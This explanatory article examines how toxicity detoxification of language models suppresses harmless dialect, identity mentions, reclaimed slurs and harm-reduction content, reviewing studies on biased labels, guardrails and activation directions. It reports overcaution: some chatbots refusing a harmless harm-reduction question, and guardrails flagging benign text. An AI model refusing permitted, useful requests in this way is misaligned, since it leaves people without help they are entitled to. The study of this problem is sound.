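# Editing toxicity out of language models: what else is suppressed, and who bears the cost

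## What it means to edit toxicity out of a language model

Language models learn to write from very large collections of text, much of it from the internet, and they pick up insults, slurs and threats from it. Detoxification is any attempt to make a trained model produce less of this language. Some methods only check the model's output. Others, called internal edits, change either the numbers the model stores permanently or the numbers it computes while it runs. An internal edit can work as intended on toxic text and still damage harmless text that resembles it.

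Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* with two versions of the first half of a tweet, in which the writer walks up to a man who is disrespecting a woman and tells him "I may be a virgin". One version was in White-aligned English (WAE). The other was in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with spellings such as "sum" and "disrespectin". GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, finished both with a crude sexual remark. The researchers then detoxified the model with PPLM, which adjusts a model's internal state as it writes. The model now continued the WAE version sensibly, with the writer trying to get the man to leave them alone, but it continued the AAE version with something about being in heaven and somebody from Michigan. With another method, GeDi, it continued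 the AAE version with a string of words about an unlimited number of visitors.

Both the WAE and AAE samples lost their vulgarity, but the AAE sample also lost its meaning. This is only one pair, and the samples differ in more than dialect, because the AAE version has a form of the n-word where the WAE version has "guy". The larger comparisons in the same paper point the same way, though.

### Inside the model

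A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each token and passes on a new list. These numbers, called activations, vary with the text. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation per token. The weights are the stored multipliers that turn one layer's output into the next layer's input, and they are the same for every text.

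A list of several thousand activations is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and some properties of text correspond to directions in that space. The usual way to find such a direction is to average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied this method to dialect, using 7,000 pairs of tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English. It subtracted the activations of one version from those of the other and averaged the differences. Adding the resulting direction while a model ran made AAE continuations of AAE text more probable, so an edit can change a model's use of dialect.

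An edit that targets toxicity can also change how a model represents dialect by accident. If the edit subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of a toxicity direction $v$ from the activations at some layer, their alignment with any other direction $f$ changes by $-\beta\,(f \cdot v)$. This change is zero when the two directions are perpendicular, but if $f$ is a dialect direction that overlaps with $v$, the edit shifts dialect too. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls unintended shifts of this kind "collateral damage". How far toxicity and dialect overlap in a given model has to be measured.

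### Ways of intervening

The methods differ in what they touch.

- A weight edit changes stored numbers. In AurA, which Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, introduced, each neuron that helps to tell toxic sentences from non-toxic ones gets a smaller output, and the better it tells them apart, the smaller. Multiplying that neuron's row of weights by the same factor makes the change permanent. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen text, also changes weights, but nobody picks the neurons.
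- Activation steering leaves the weights alone. It adds, removes or rescales a direction in the activations while the model generates text, and an operator can turn it up, down or off.
- Preference training starts from comparisons. People, or another model, judge which of two answers is better, and training shifts the weights towards the preferred kind. A model can learn to refuse this way as well as to be polite.
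- An output filter works on finished text. The one that Xu and colleagues tested had GPT-2 write ten continuations and returned the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

Some methods fall between these. GeDi, for example, mixes a second, smaller model's probabilities into the next-token probabilities without changing weights or activations.

The difference between filters and internal edits matters for anyone whose writing resembles the text being targeted. A filter can block a good answer, but the model still processes the user's message exactly as before. After an internal edit, the user's message also passes through the altered layers, so the model may get worse at understanding African American English (AAE) as well as producing it.

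### What counts as toxic

To edit toxicity out of a model, an engineer first needs labeled examples of it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reproduces a typical rating question, which asks how toxic a comment from a news website is. The possible answers are "not toxic", "hard to say", "toxic" and "very toxic". "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. Language models gave the ratings in that study, whereas people rated the older datasets behind most detoxification work.

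A toxicity classifier is a model trained on such labels to score how likely people are to judge new text toxic. For a decade the standard one was Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but Perspective's definition of toxicity remains in datasets and successor tools.

That definition is disputed. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Jigsaw publicly describes a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to annotators require only one of the two. The classifier therefore learned a broader definition than the one its users read. The evidence that toxicity reliably drives people away is also shaky. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media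 feeds made people spend less time there.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, go further and argue that no string of words is toxic by itself. Toxicity arises when an audience, in a given context, perceives a breach of its norms and experiences stress as a result. The same word can be an insult from a stranger, a greeting between friends, or a quotation in an appeal to a moderator. They still accept ordinary classifiers as estimates of perceived norm violation in an assumed context, provided someone states that context and it fits. That seems workable for a moderator who knows the forum. It helps much less with an internal edit, because people will use the edited model in every context, including those the annotators never imagined.

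### Locality and collateral suppression

Locality, or specificity, is the degree to which an edit changes only what its makers meant to change. Collateral suppression is a failure of locality in which an edit aimed at toxic text reduces the model's quality, understanding or willingness to answer on harmless text. The incoherent AAE continuation is an example of lost quality, and over-refusal, which means refusing safe questions, is an example of lost willingness.

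Loss of understanding is harder to see, and researchers usually look for it with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text that somebody else has written. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 1/20 every time, the perplexity is 20. Lower is better. Perplexity has a blind spot, since a model can predict a question very well and still refuse to answer it.

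Language models can have weaknesses on African American English (AAE) that a detoxifying edit did not cause. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that five of six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" as the better continuation of "But I ain't doing no dishes", though the researchers had made no such edit. A fair test of an edit therefore compares performance on the same texts before and after it, to see whether performance fell more on AAE than on matched WAE.

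The choice of texts determines what such a comparison can detect. Suau and colleagues checked AurA's side effects on Wikipedia perplexity and common-sense questions, which are reasonable tests of general ability. A model could pass both and still have lost much of its ability to process a dialect that hardly appears in Wikipedia.

### Four kinds of harmless text

Four kinds of text are especially exposed, for different reasons.

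With dialect, the risk lies in the form of a sentence. "Imma stay in my room" is an ordinary remark in AAE, which over 30 million people speak and which has its own consistent grammar. For example, habitual "be", as in "he be working", marks something a person does regularly. A writer can usually put the same message into Standard American English, so researchers can test the effects of form and content separately.

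An identity mention is part of what a sentence is about. "I am a gay man" names a group without hostility, yet in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, sentences like this scored as toxic merely because they named the identity. A reader can normally tell from the words alone that such a sentence isn't toxic.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge. A woman may greet her closest friends with the b-word and mean only affection. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish "insular" reclamation, which expresses camaraderie within the group, from "pride" reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to it. They asked members of the relevant communities to annotate 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement was low, at 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether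 such a post is harmless depends on who wrote it and to whom, and often neither in-group readers nor an edit to the model can determine that from the text.

Harm-reduction content is practical information that makes a risky activity less dangerous without requiring people to stop. In its *Principles of Harm Reduction*, the National Harm Reduction Coalition judges success by people's quality of life and well-being, not necessarily by whether all drug use ends. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) includes the test question "Is it safe to drive after taking methoxetamine?", which is harmless because of its purpose.

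Harm-reduction content contains nothing rude, so it would not count as toxic under the usual definition. It is at risk when developers fold toxicity into a wider category of harmful content and train the model to refuse all of it. Evidence about rude language should not be used as evidence about these refusals.

### From label to affected text

A toxicity edit would harm the model's handling of harmless text in three steps. First, labels mark some harmless text as toxic. Next, a search guided by those labels picks out neurons or directions inside the model that also respond to the harmless text. Finally, the edit weakens those neurons or directions, and the model handles that text less well. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

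The first link is well documented. Hartmann and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both draw on studies in which annotators or classifiers over-flagged AAE, and identity mentions are over-flagged too. The second is mostly inference about what a search for toxic neurons would find. AurA chose its neurons using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a Jigsaw dataset, and if those labels carry a dialect bias, some of the neurons may carry it too. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which presents a recent steering method, acknowledges the general risk that biased contrastive data may reinforce undesirable biases.

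Xu and colleagues measured the damage directly. Every method for which they report perplexity, including PPLM, raised it more on harmless text in African American English and harmless text mentioning minority identities than on harmless White-Aligned English. Those measurements come from GPT-2 and the techniques of 2020. The evidence that biased labels caused the damage is weaker than the evidence for the damage itself. The methods shared the same labelled data and failed in the same direction, which fits that explanation, but Xu and colleagues left repairing the labels and repeating the test to future work.

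The evidence on reclaimed slurs comes only from classifiers. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran eight language-model systems and Perspective on the annotated posts from *IYKYK* and found that agreement with the community majority was close to chance, and lowest for the n-word. Some of this must reflect disagreement among the annotators themselves. Applying the result to edited models, which write text rather than judge it, requires a further inference.

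In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four ordinary chatbots how to use a wheel filter, a harm-reduction device that removes particles and bacteria from a drug solution before injection. Llama 4 and a DeepSeek R1 model refused, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered. Nobody outside the companies can say which part of training produced the refusals, and no known study has tested a current internal toxicity edit on all four kinds of text.

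## How toxicity labels come to mark dialect, identity terms and reclaimed slurs

Toxicity labels can mislead a classifier in two ways. In annotation bias, raters misread comments, often because they don't know the dialect or community the comments come from. In sampling bias, the raters may judge every comment correctly, but the collection of comments is lopsided. If most comments containing the word "gay" are insults, a classifier trained on them can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity, even though no rater marked the word as toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists both as possible causes of biased toxicity scores, along with the mix of people who comment online, but measures the bias "regardless of the source". An auditor can measure bias without knowing its cause, but anyone who wants to repair the labels has to know it, because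 better raters can't fix a lopsided collection, and extra comments don't help much if the raters misread those too.

### Identity terms

Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) attributed these scores to sampling bias in the training data, which were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also several times more common in toxic comments, and "Muslim" was twice as common. Some other group names hardly differed. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, and "atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments.

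These percentages show how strong a clue the word was. About 9.6% of the comments in the held-out test set were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{“gay”})=\frac{P(\text{“gay”}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{“gay”})}=\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58,$$

so more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about a tenth of comments in general. The same calculation gives roughly 19% for "Muslim" and 11% for "black". A classifier that has seen few friendly uses of "gay" has little reason to tell a self-description from an insult, and the raters need not have made a single mistake.

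To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing each of the worst-affected terms until the term's share of toxic examples matched that of the rest of the dataset. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless (they checked 1,000 passages and confirmed that 99.5% were). They added 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original data. To test whether extra data of any sort would have helped, they also made a control version with 4,620 random passages instead.

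To test the classifiers they built 77,000 sentences from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", half of them toxic, and filled the gap with one identity term after another. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that a classifier flags as toxic. For each term $t$ they took the gap between that term's rate and the overall rate, and added up the gaps:

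$$\sum_{t}\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\right|.$$

The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the balanced data and rose slightly to 77.7 with the random passages. General performance barely changed. AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, went from 0.960 to 0.959.

So an easy repair did almost no harm, but it removed only a little over a quarter of the disparity. For it to work, someone must also list the affected words in advance, which Dixon and colleagues name as a limitation, and find a large supply of text that uses those words and is almost certainly harmless. Wikipedia articles supply plenty of neutral sentences about gay people, but hardly any in African American English (AAE), and they don't show friends greeting each other with a reclaimed slur.

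### Dialect

With dialect, the raters themselves may be a source of error. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) opens with pairs of phrases that mean much the same thing to speakers of African American English (AAE). Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

Sap and colleagues then examined two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labeled and researchers widely used to train hate speech detectors. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using an existing model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35). The correlations with the hate speech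 labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. AAE was therefore associated mostly with labels for rudeness, which is also what toxicity means in the data behind most detoxification work.

Classifiers trained on these tweets made very different mistakes on the two dialects. Each row below gives the share of tweets to which the classifier assigned a label that the human raters had not.

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned English tweets |
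|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The 46.3% refers to AAE tweets that the raters had labeled inoffensive, so the classifier flagged tweets that the people who labeled its training data had not. Both classifiers also made the opposite error, labeling problem tweets "none", more often when the tweets were in White-aligned English.

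The pattern held on new tweets, including a set whose authors had stated their own race, so it doesn't depend entirely on the dialect estimator. On that set, the classifier trained on the smaller collection rated tweets by African American authors 20.0% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. Sap and colleagues explicitly assumed here that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect.

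This doesn't yet prove that raters misread anything. The dialect estimator counts vocabulary, and the words that mark a tweet as AAE include "ass" and a form of the n-word, which many raters would mark as offensive in any dialect. The smaller collection also began with a search for about 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, so an AAE tweet could be included because it contained one of those terms, which is sampling bias again.

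The strongest evidence of misreading comes from an experiment that changed only the instructions. Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. The control group saw only the text. The second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a hint about the author's race. The third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race directly. Workers in the control group said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings, compared with 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. Asked whether the tweet offended them personally, workers said yes 26.9% of the time in the control group and 18.0% when they considered race. Showing the dialect alone had no significant effect on that question.

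Part of the association between AAE and offensiveness therefore came from what the raters didn't know, or didn't stop to think about. The remaining "yes" answers are harder to interpret, since some of the tweets were presumably rude. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may adjust their answers. The prompt may therefore have made raters more polite without improving their understanding of AAE. The experiment also didn't train a classifier on the new ratings, so it shows that the labels can change but not how much fairer the resulting classifier would be.

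### Filters and guardrails in 2026

Developers of current language models use automatic judgments of harm at two points. A pretraining filter removes unwanted text before the model learns from it, and a guardrail, usually a separate language model, checks users' requests and the model's answers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared how often each flagged sentences that mention different groups.

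| System | What it is | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | list of sexual vocabulary | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | classifier trained on banned Reddit forums | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | guardrail from Meta | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | guardrail from academic research | 33.0% | 48.1% |
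| Qwen3Guard | guardrail from Alibaba | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions at least roughly one and a half times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. Llama-Guard, for example, flagged 30.1% of sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men.

However, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't mean that Llama-Guard would block 38% of everything written about transgender people. A sentence could be included because it contained a sexual word from the Shutterstock list, and the guardrails agreed with this list much more than with the other filters. If web pages that mention transgender people are more often pornographic, the guardrails could be flagging the pornography. The results for Central America make this explanation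 look plausible. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences about the region, against 26.2% for other regions, and the Shutterstock list caught 99.3%. Names of countries and nationalities alone are unlikely to have caused such high rates. A batch of adult pages could have, but Stranisci and colleagues don't break the figures down by type of page.

The result for Dolma matters for internal edits because developers often take their toxic examples from Jigsaw's datasets, as Suau and colleagues did for AurA. Dolma is the only one of the seven whose training data came from Jigsaw, and it flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. But it flagged 50.9% of sentences about people who are questioning their gender and 23.5% of sentences about men. Bias in a set of labels evidently has to be checked group by group, because a dataset whose labels are biased against "gay" may not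 be biased against "transgender".

Two linguistics undergraduates on an internship then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes the characters in a story, including a "blonde baby dyke" and a drag queen who seems to stand in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. The two annotators agreed on 85% of their decisions, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers had also picked the 500 sentences to include many on which the systems disagreed. The question was about removal, so an annotator could find a sentence rude and still keep it. The 88.5% is good evidence that these filters remove a lot that ordinary readers would keep, but it isn't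 an estimate of their error rate across the web.

Slang that contains no slurs can also trigger these classifiers. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,405 sentences of queer slang from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, all of which annotators had judged harmless. The Dolma classifier labeled 7.8% of them toxic, and a version of HateBERT further trained on implicit hate speech labeled 31.2% toxic. Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some with "throw shade" or "drag family" scored about as high. Many of these phrases come from Black and Latine drag communities, so a classifier can misread both the dialect and the topic.

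### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case because the text is often identical to an insult. Chance and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Robin Jeshion, between pride and insular reclamation, that helps explain why. Speakers who reclaim a word with pride present it as an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer". After insular reclamation, the word remains unacceptable as a name for the group, as with the n-word. Someone who writes that she is a "big black b*tch" and loves it gives readers some evidence of pride. A man who writes about getting drunk with his friends and calls them the n-word gives readers much less to go on beyond what they know about him.

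In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much judgments of harm depend on who is speaking. They made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, replacing the slur in each with a blank. They then filled the blanks with eight different slurs to create a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. Six transgender and non-binary annotators gave each sentence two ratings, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, then assuming that the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% harmful when they assumed an outsider.

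Some of that gap comes from the instructions. They listed many harms, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, but most counted only "if an outgroup member" did them. For in-group authors, annotators had just two criteria, which were causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system. The annotators' own judgment still mattered, but the definition had already determined much of the result.

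Dorn and colleagues then gave the sentences to Perspective, an open-source classifier called Detoxify, and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). For in-group authors, no system had a precision above 0.40 in any condition, which means at least 60% of the sentences each system flagged were harmless according to the annotators. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.18, compared with about 0.16 for flagging every sentence.

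The models did even worse on sentences whose wording shows that the speaker belongs to the group being discussed. One template says that not all members of the group "do coding and stuff" and that "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" marks the speaker as a member. On sentences like this, precision with a plain prompt was between 0.05 and 0.08 for the three language models. Precision dropped partly because very few of these sentences were harmful, and it falls when there are fewer harmful sentences to find. But the models also clearly weren't using the wording to identify the speaker as a member. Under the plain prompt, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's harm scores, and at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' scores.

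Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, which makes all the systems look worse than they would on ordinary posts. The dataset is a collection of one classifier's probable mistakes, and other classifiers with similar training data are likely to share them. It is useful for testing whether a system can handle difficult cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they come up.

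The annotators of QueerReclaimLex agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80 when they assumed an in-group author. In IYKYK, the corpus from Chance and colleagues, agreement was only 0.06 to 0.21. Differences between the studies help explain the gap. They used different statistics and different slurs. For QueerReclaimLex, Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed definition that favored in-group speakers, started from tweets that seemed non-derogatory, and dropped 88 sentences on which the two ratings were opposite. Chance and colleagues gave 21 annotators no training, included hostile posts, and kept the disagreements because they wanted to study them.

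Annotators agreed most on whether a post was derogatory, with agreement scores between 0.19 for the n-word and 0.33 for the b-word. They agreed much less on whether the use was pride, insular or neither. All annotators chose the same label for only 3 to 7% of posts, and that label was almost always "neither". Merging pride and insular into a single "reclaimed" label hardly improved agreement, which was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and slightly below zero, or no better than chance, for the n-word.

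Annotators disagreed partly because some lacked context. One took a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Their personal histories also played a part. A transgender interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur and saw it as belonging to cisgender gay men, so even who counts as "in-group" is a matter of opinion. The annotators came from networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so they are not a representative sample of their communities, and a broader sample might disagree more.

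Chance and colleagues also asked whether each post should be reported as hate speech, once supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once supposing that the author did not. They then compared the share of "yes" answers with Perspective's score for identity attacks. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. In effect, Perspective scored every post as if an outsider had written it, and every post with the n-word scored at least 0.40. For the b-word, the gaps were small in both cases (0.18 and 0.22). One of the largest errors was on a post about smoking that used a British slang word for cigarettes, which is also a homophobic slur.

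### After Perspective

Jigsaw is closing Perspective. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Perspective's likely successors are language models that apply a moderation policy written in ordinary words, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. In principle, a platform that wants to protect reclaimed slurs can write that into the policy instead of collecting new labels.

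Chance and Chang tested whether it works by comparing those four moderation systems with four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and the chat model WildLlama) on the IYKYK posts. Agreement with the annotators' majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 in Cohen's kappa. The majority labeled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses, so a system could be right that often by answering "reclaimed" every time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with extra help in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its makers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not tweets. As a group, the moderation systems did no better than the general-purpose models.

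Of the three slurs, the systems did worst on the n-word, which Chance and Chang interpret as a burden that falls mainly on Black users. That may be right, but their figures can't establish it, because they scored the systems against the majority vote on whether a use was reclaimed, and the annotators of n-word posts had agreed on that question no better than chance. No system could score well against those labels, and another Black reader might not either. The slurs rank in the same order by model performance and by human agreement. The evidence from Perspective is better on this point, because the gap between 0.42 and 0.14 comes from comparing the same scores with the same annotators' answers about two imagined authors.

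The extra help was a prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" instead of only asking which one applied to the slur. Chance and Chang call this steering, but it changes only the prompt and nothing inside the model. The definitions raised F1, a score that combines precision with the share of reclaimed posts found, for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma. They lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama, whose changed answers were more often wrong than right. They couldn't affect LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard, whose output doesn't depend on a definition in the prompt.

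Even the gains are not clear evidence that the models got better at telling reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. ShieldGemma improved the most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a line to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The line lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 on reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 on derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform drop that doesn't improve the model's ability to distinguish the two. That seems slightly too harsh, since the drop was about twice as large on reclaimed posts, but a platform using this policy would also miss more real abuse.

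The models' explanations changed more than their decisions. Without definitions, the explanations mentioned features of the posts, such as emoji, hashtags or an affectionate tone, but with definitions they mostly repeated the prompt. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why an n-word post was *derogatory*. A developer reading those explanations might think the model had understood the policy when it had mainly picked up the wording. All eight systems date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well do better, though even a better model has no information about who wrote a post unless someone supplies it.

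### Repairing the labels

The simplest response is to give raters the context they lack. This partly works for dialect, as the drop from 42.5% to 33.1% in Sap and colleagues' experiment shows, and it is easy to do because software can estimate the dialect from the text. For reclaimed slurs, the missing context is who is speaking, which Dorn and colleagues tried supplying to models. Telling LLaMA 2 that an in-group member had written the post barely changed its F1 score (0.31 to 0.30), but adding four worked examples with explanations raised it to 0.53. GPT-3.5 improved similarly, while Mistral got slightly worse. Some models can therefore use this information when given examples, but it is rarely available in practice. Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess it, because that would mean building a system to infer people's race and sexuality from their posts.

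Another option is to hire raters from the communities concerned. They know the language better and would probably not mistake a greeting for a threat. QueerReclaimLex shows that they can agree with each other when they work from a shared definition and know who is speaking. IYKYK shows that they can disagree without those conditions, which most toxicity datasets lack.

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did. Veloso and colleagues tried something similar with a language model, training OLMo-1B, a small open model, further on their harmless slang. Its score on WinoQueer, a test of anti-queer stereotypes, improved for every group. It also became better at predicting queer slang, but they measured this on the dataset they had trained it on, so some improvement was bound to appear. Among 25 versions of a similar model trained on different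 data, those that looked less biased on WinoQueer tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. The correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with a good score on a stereotype test can handle a community's language.

Low agreement within a community limits every one of these remedies. Relabeling and in-group raters both have to end in a label, usually a majority vote, and balanced training needs examples that somebody can confidently call harmless. A formula from psychometrics, Spearman–Brown, gives a rough idea of how reliable the average of $k$ ratings is if the agreement between two raters is $\rho$:

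$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

IYKYK reported agreement of 0.19 on whether an n-word post is derogatory. At that level, six raters give a reliability of about 0.58, and reaching 0.80 would take about 17, far more than most dataset budgets allow. Agreement on whether the use is reclaimed was around zero, so adding raters would not help.

Adding raters can only remove noise. If half of a community would welcome a post and the other half would report it, a thousand raters will measure the split precisely but won't settle what the label should be. Chance and colleagues argue for keeping such disagreement in the data, and a moderation system can use it, for example by sending divided cases to a person or letting users choose their own settings. It is less clear how an internal edit could use it. The usual methods for finding toxic neurons or directions start by sorting texts into toxic and non-toxic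 groups, so a post that divides its own community has to go into one group or be left out.

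## How toxicity is located inside a model, and what is found along with it

Researchers usually locate toxicity inside a model by comparing its activations on toxic and non-toxic texts. The comparison picks up every consistent difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to toxicity. If the toxic set contains more African American English (AAE), the resulting "toxicity direction" will be partly a dialect direction.

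### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means, the same subtraction of averages that researchers have used to find a dialect direction. A researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and either averages them over all the tokens of a text or keeps only those of the last token. If $h(x)$ is the result for text $x$, $T$ is the toxic set and $N$ the non-toxic set, the toxicity direction is

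$$v=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x).$$

Instead of subtracting a fixed multiple of $v$, an edit can project $v$ out, which removes exactly as much of the direction as each activation contains. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, write the projection as

$$h' = h-\hat v\,(\hat v\cdot h),$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ rescaled to length 1.

The main alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations $h$ as input instead of the text. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic as $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates fit the labels, and $w$ then serves as the toxicity direction.

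Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, trained a probe to detect toxicity from the final-layer activations of GPT-2 Large, using 159,571 of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, of which 15,294 were toxic. The probe classified 91% of the held-out comments correctly, but answering "non-toxic" every time would have scored about 90% if the same proportion of those comments were toxic. Yet subtracting the probe's direction cut the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.415 to 0.224, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a direction will work as an edit.

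A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Shaik argues in *Redefining Experts* that earlier work on neurons conflated the parts of a model that detect toxicity with the parts that generate it. An edit that weakens the detecting parts might even make the output more toxic. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models and found that those that encoded the toxicity of their input more strongly tended to write less toxic output. Further tests indicated that the relationship was causal.

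### A worked example of contamination

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let $t$ be the toxicity direction and $d$ the dialect direction, at right angles to each other and both of length 1. A toxic text has $t$ added to its activations, an AAE text has $d$ added, and a toxic AAE text has both. Suppose that 60% of the toxic set and 10% of the non-toxic set is in AAE. The averages are then $t+0.6d$ and $0.1d$, and the difference of means is

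$$v=t+0.5d.$$

A harmless AAE text has the activation $d$. Projecting out $v$ turns it into

$$d-\frac{d\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v=d-\frac{0.5}{1.25}\,(t+0.5d)=0.8d-0.4t.$$

The text has lost 20% of its dialect component. It has also moved 0.4 units in the direction opposite to toxicity, although it had no toxicity to remove.

If $r$ is the difference between the two shares of AAE, then $v=t+rd$, $d\cdot v=r$ and $v\cdot v=1+r^2$, so the fraction of the dialect component lost is

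$$\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}.$$

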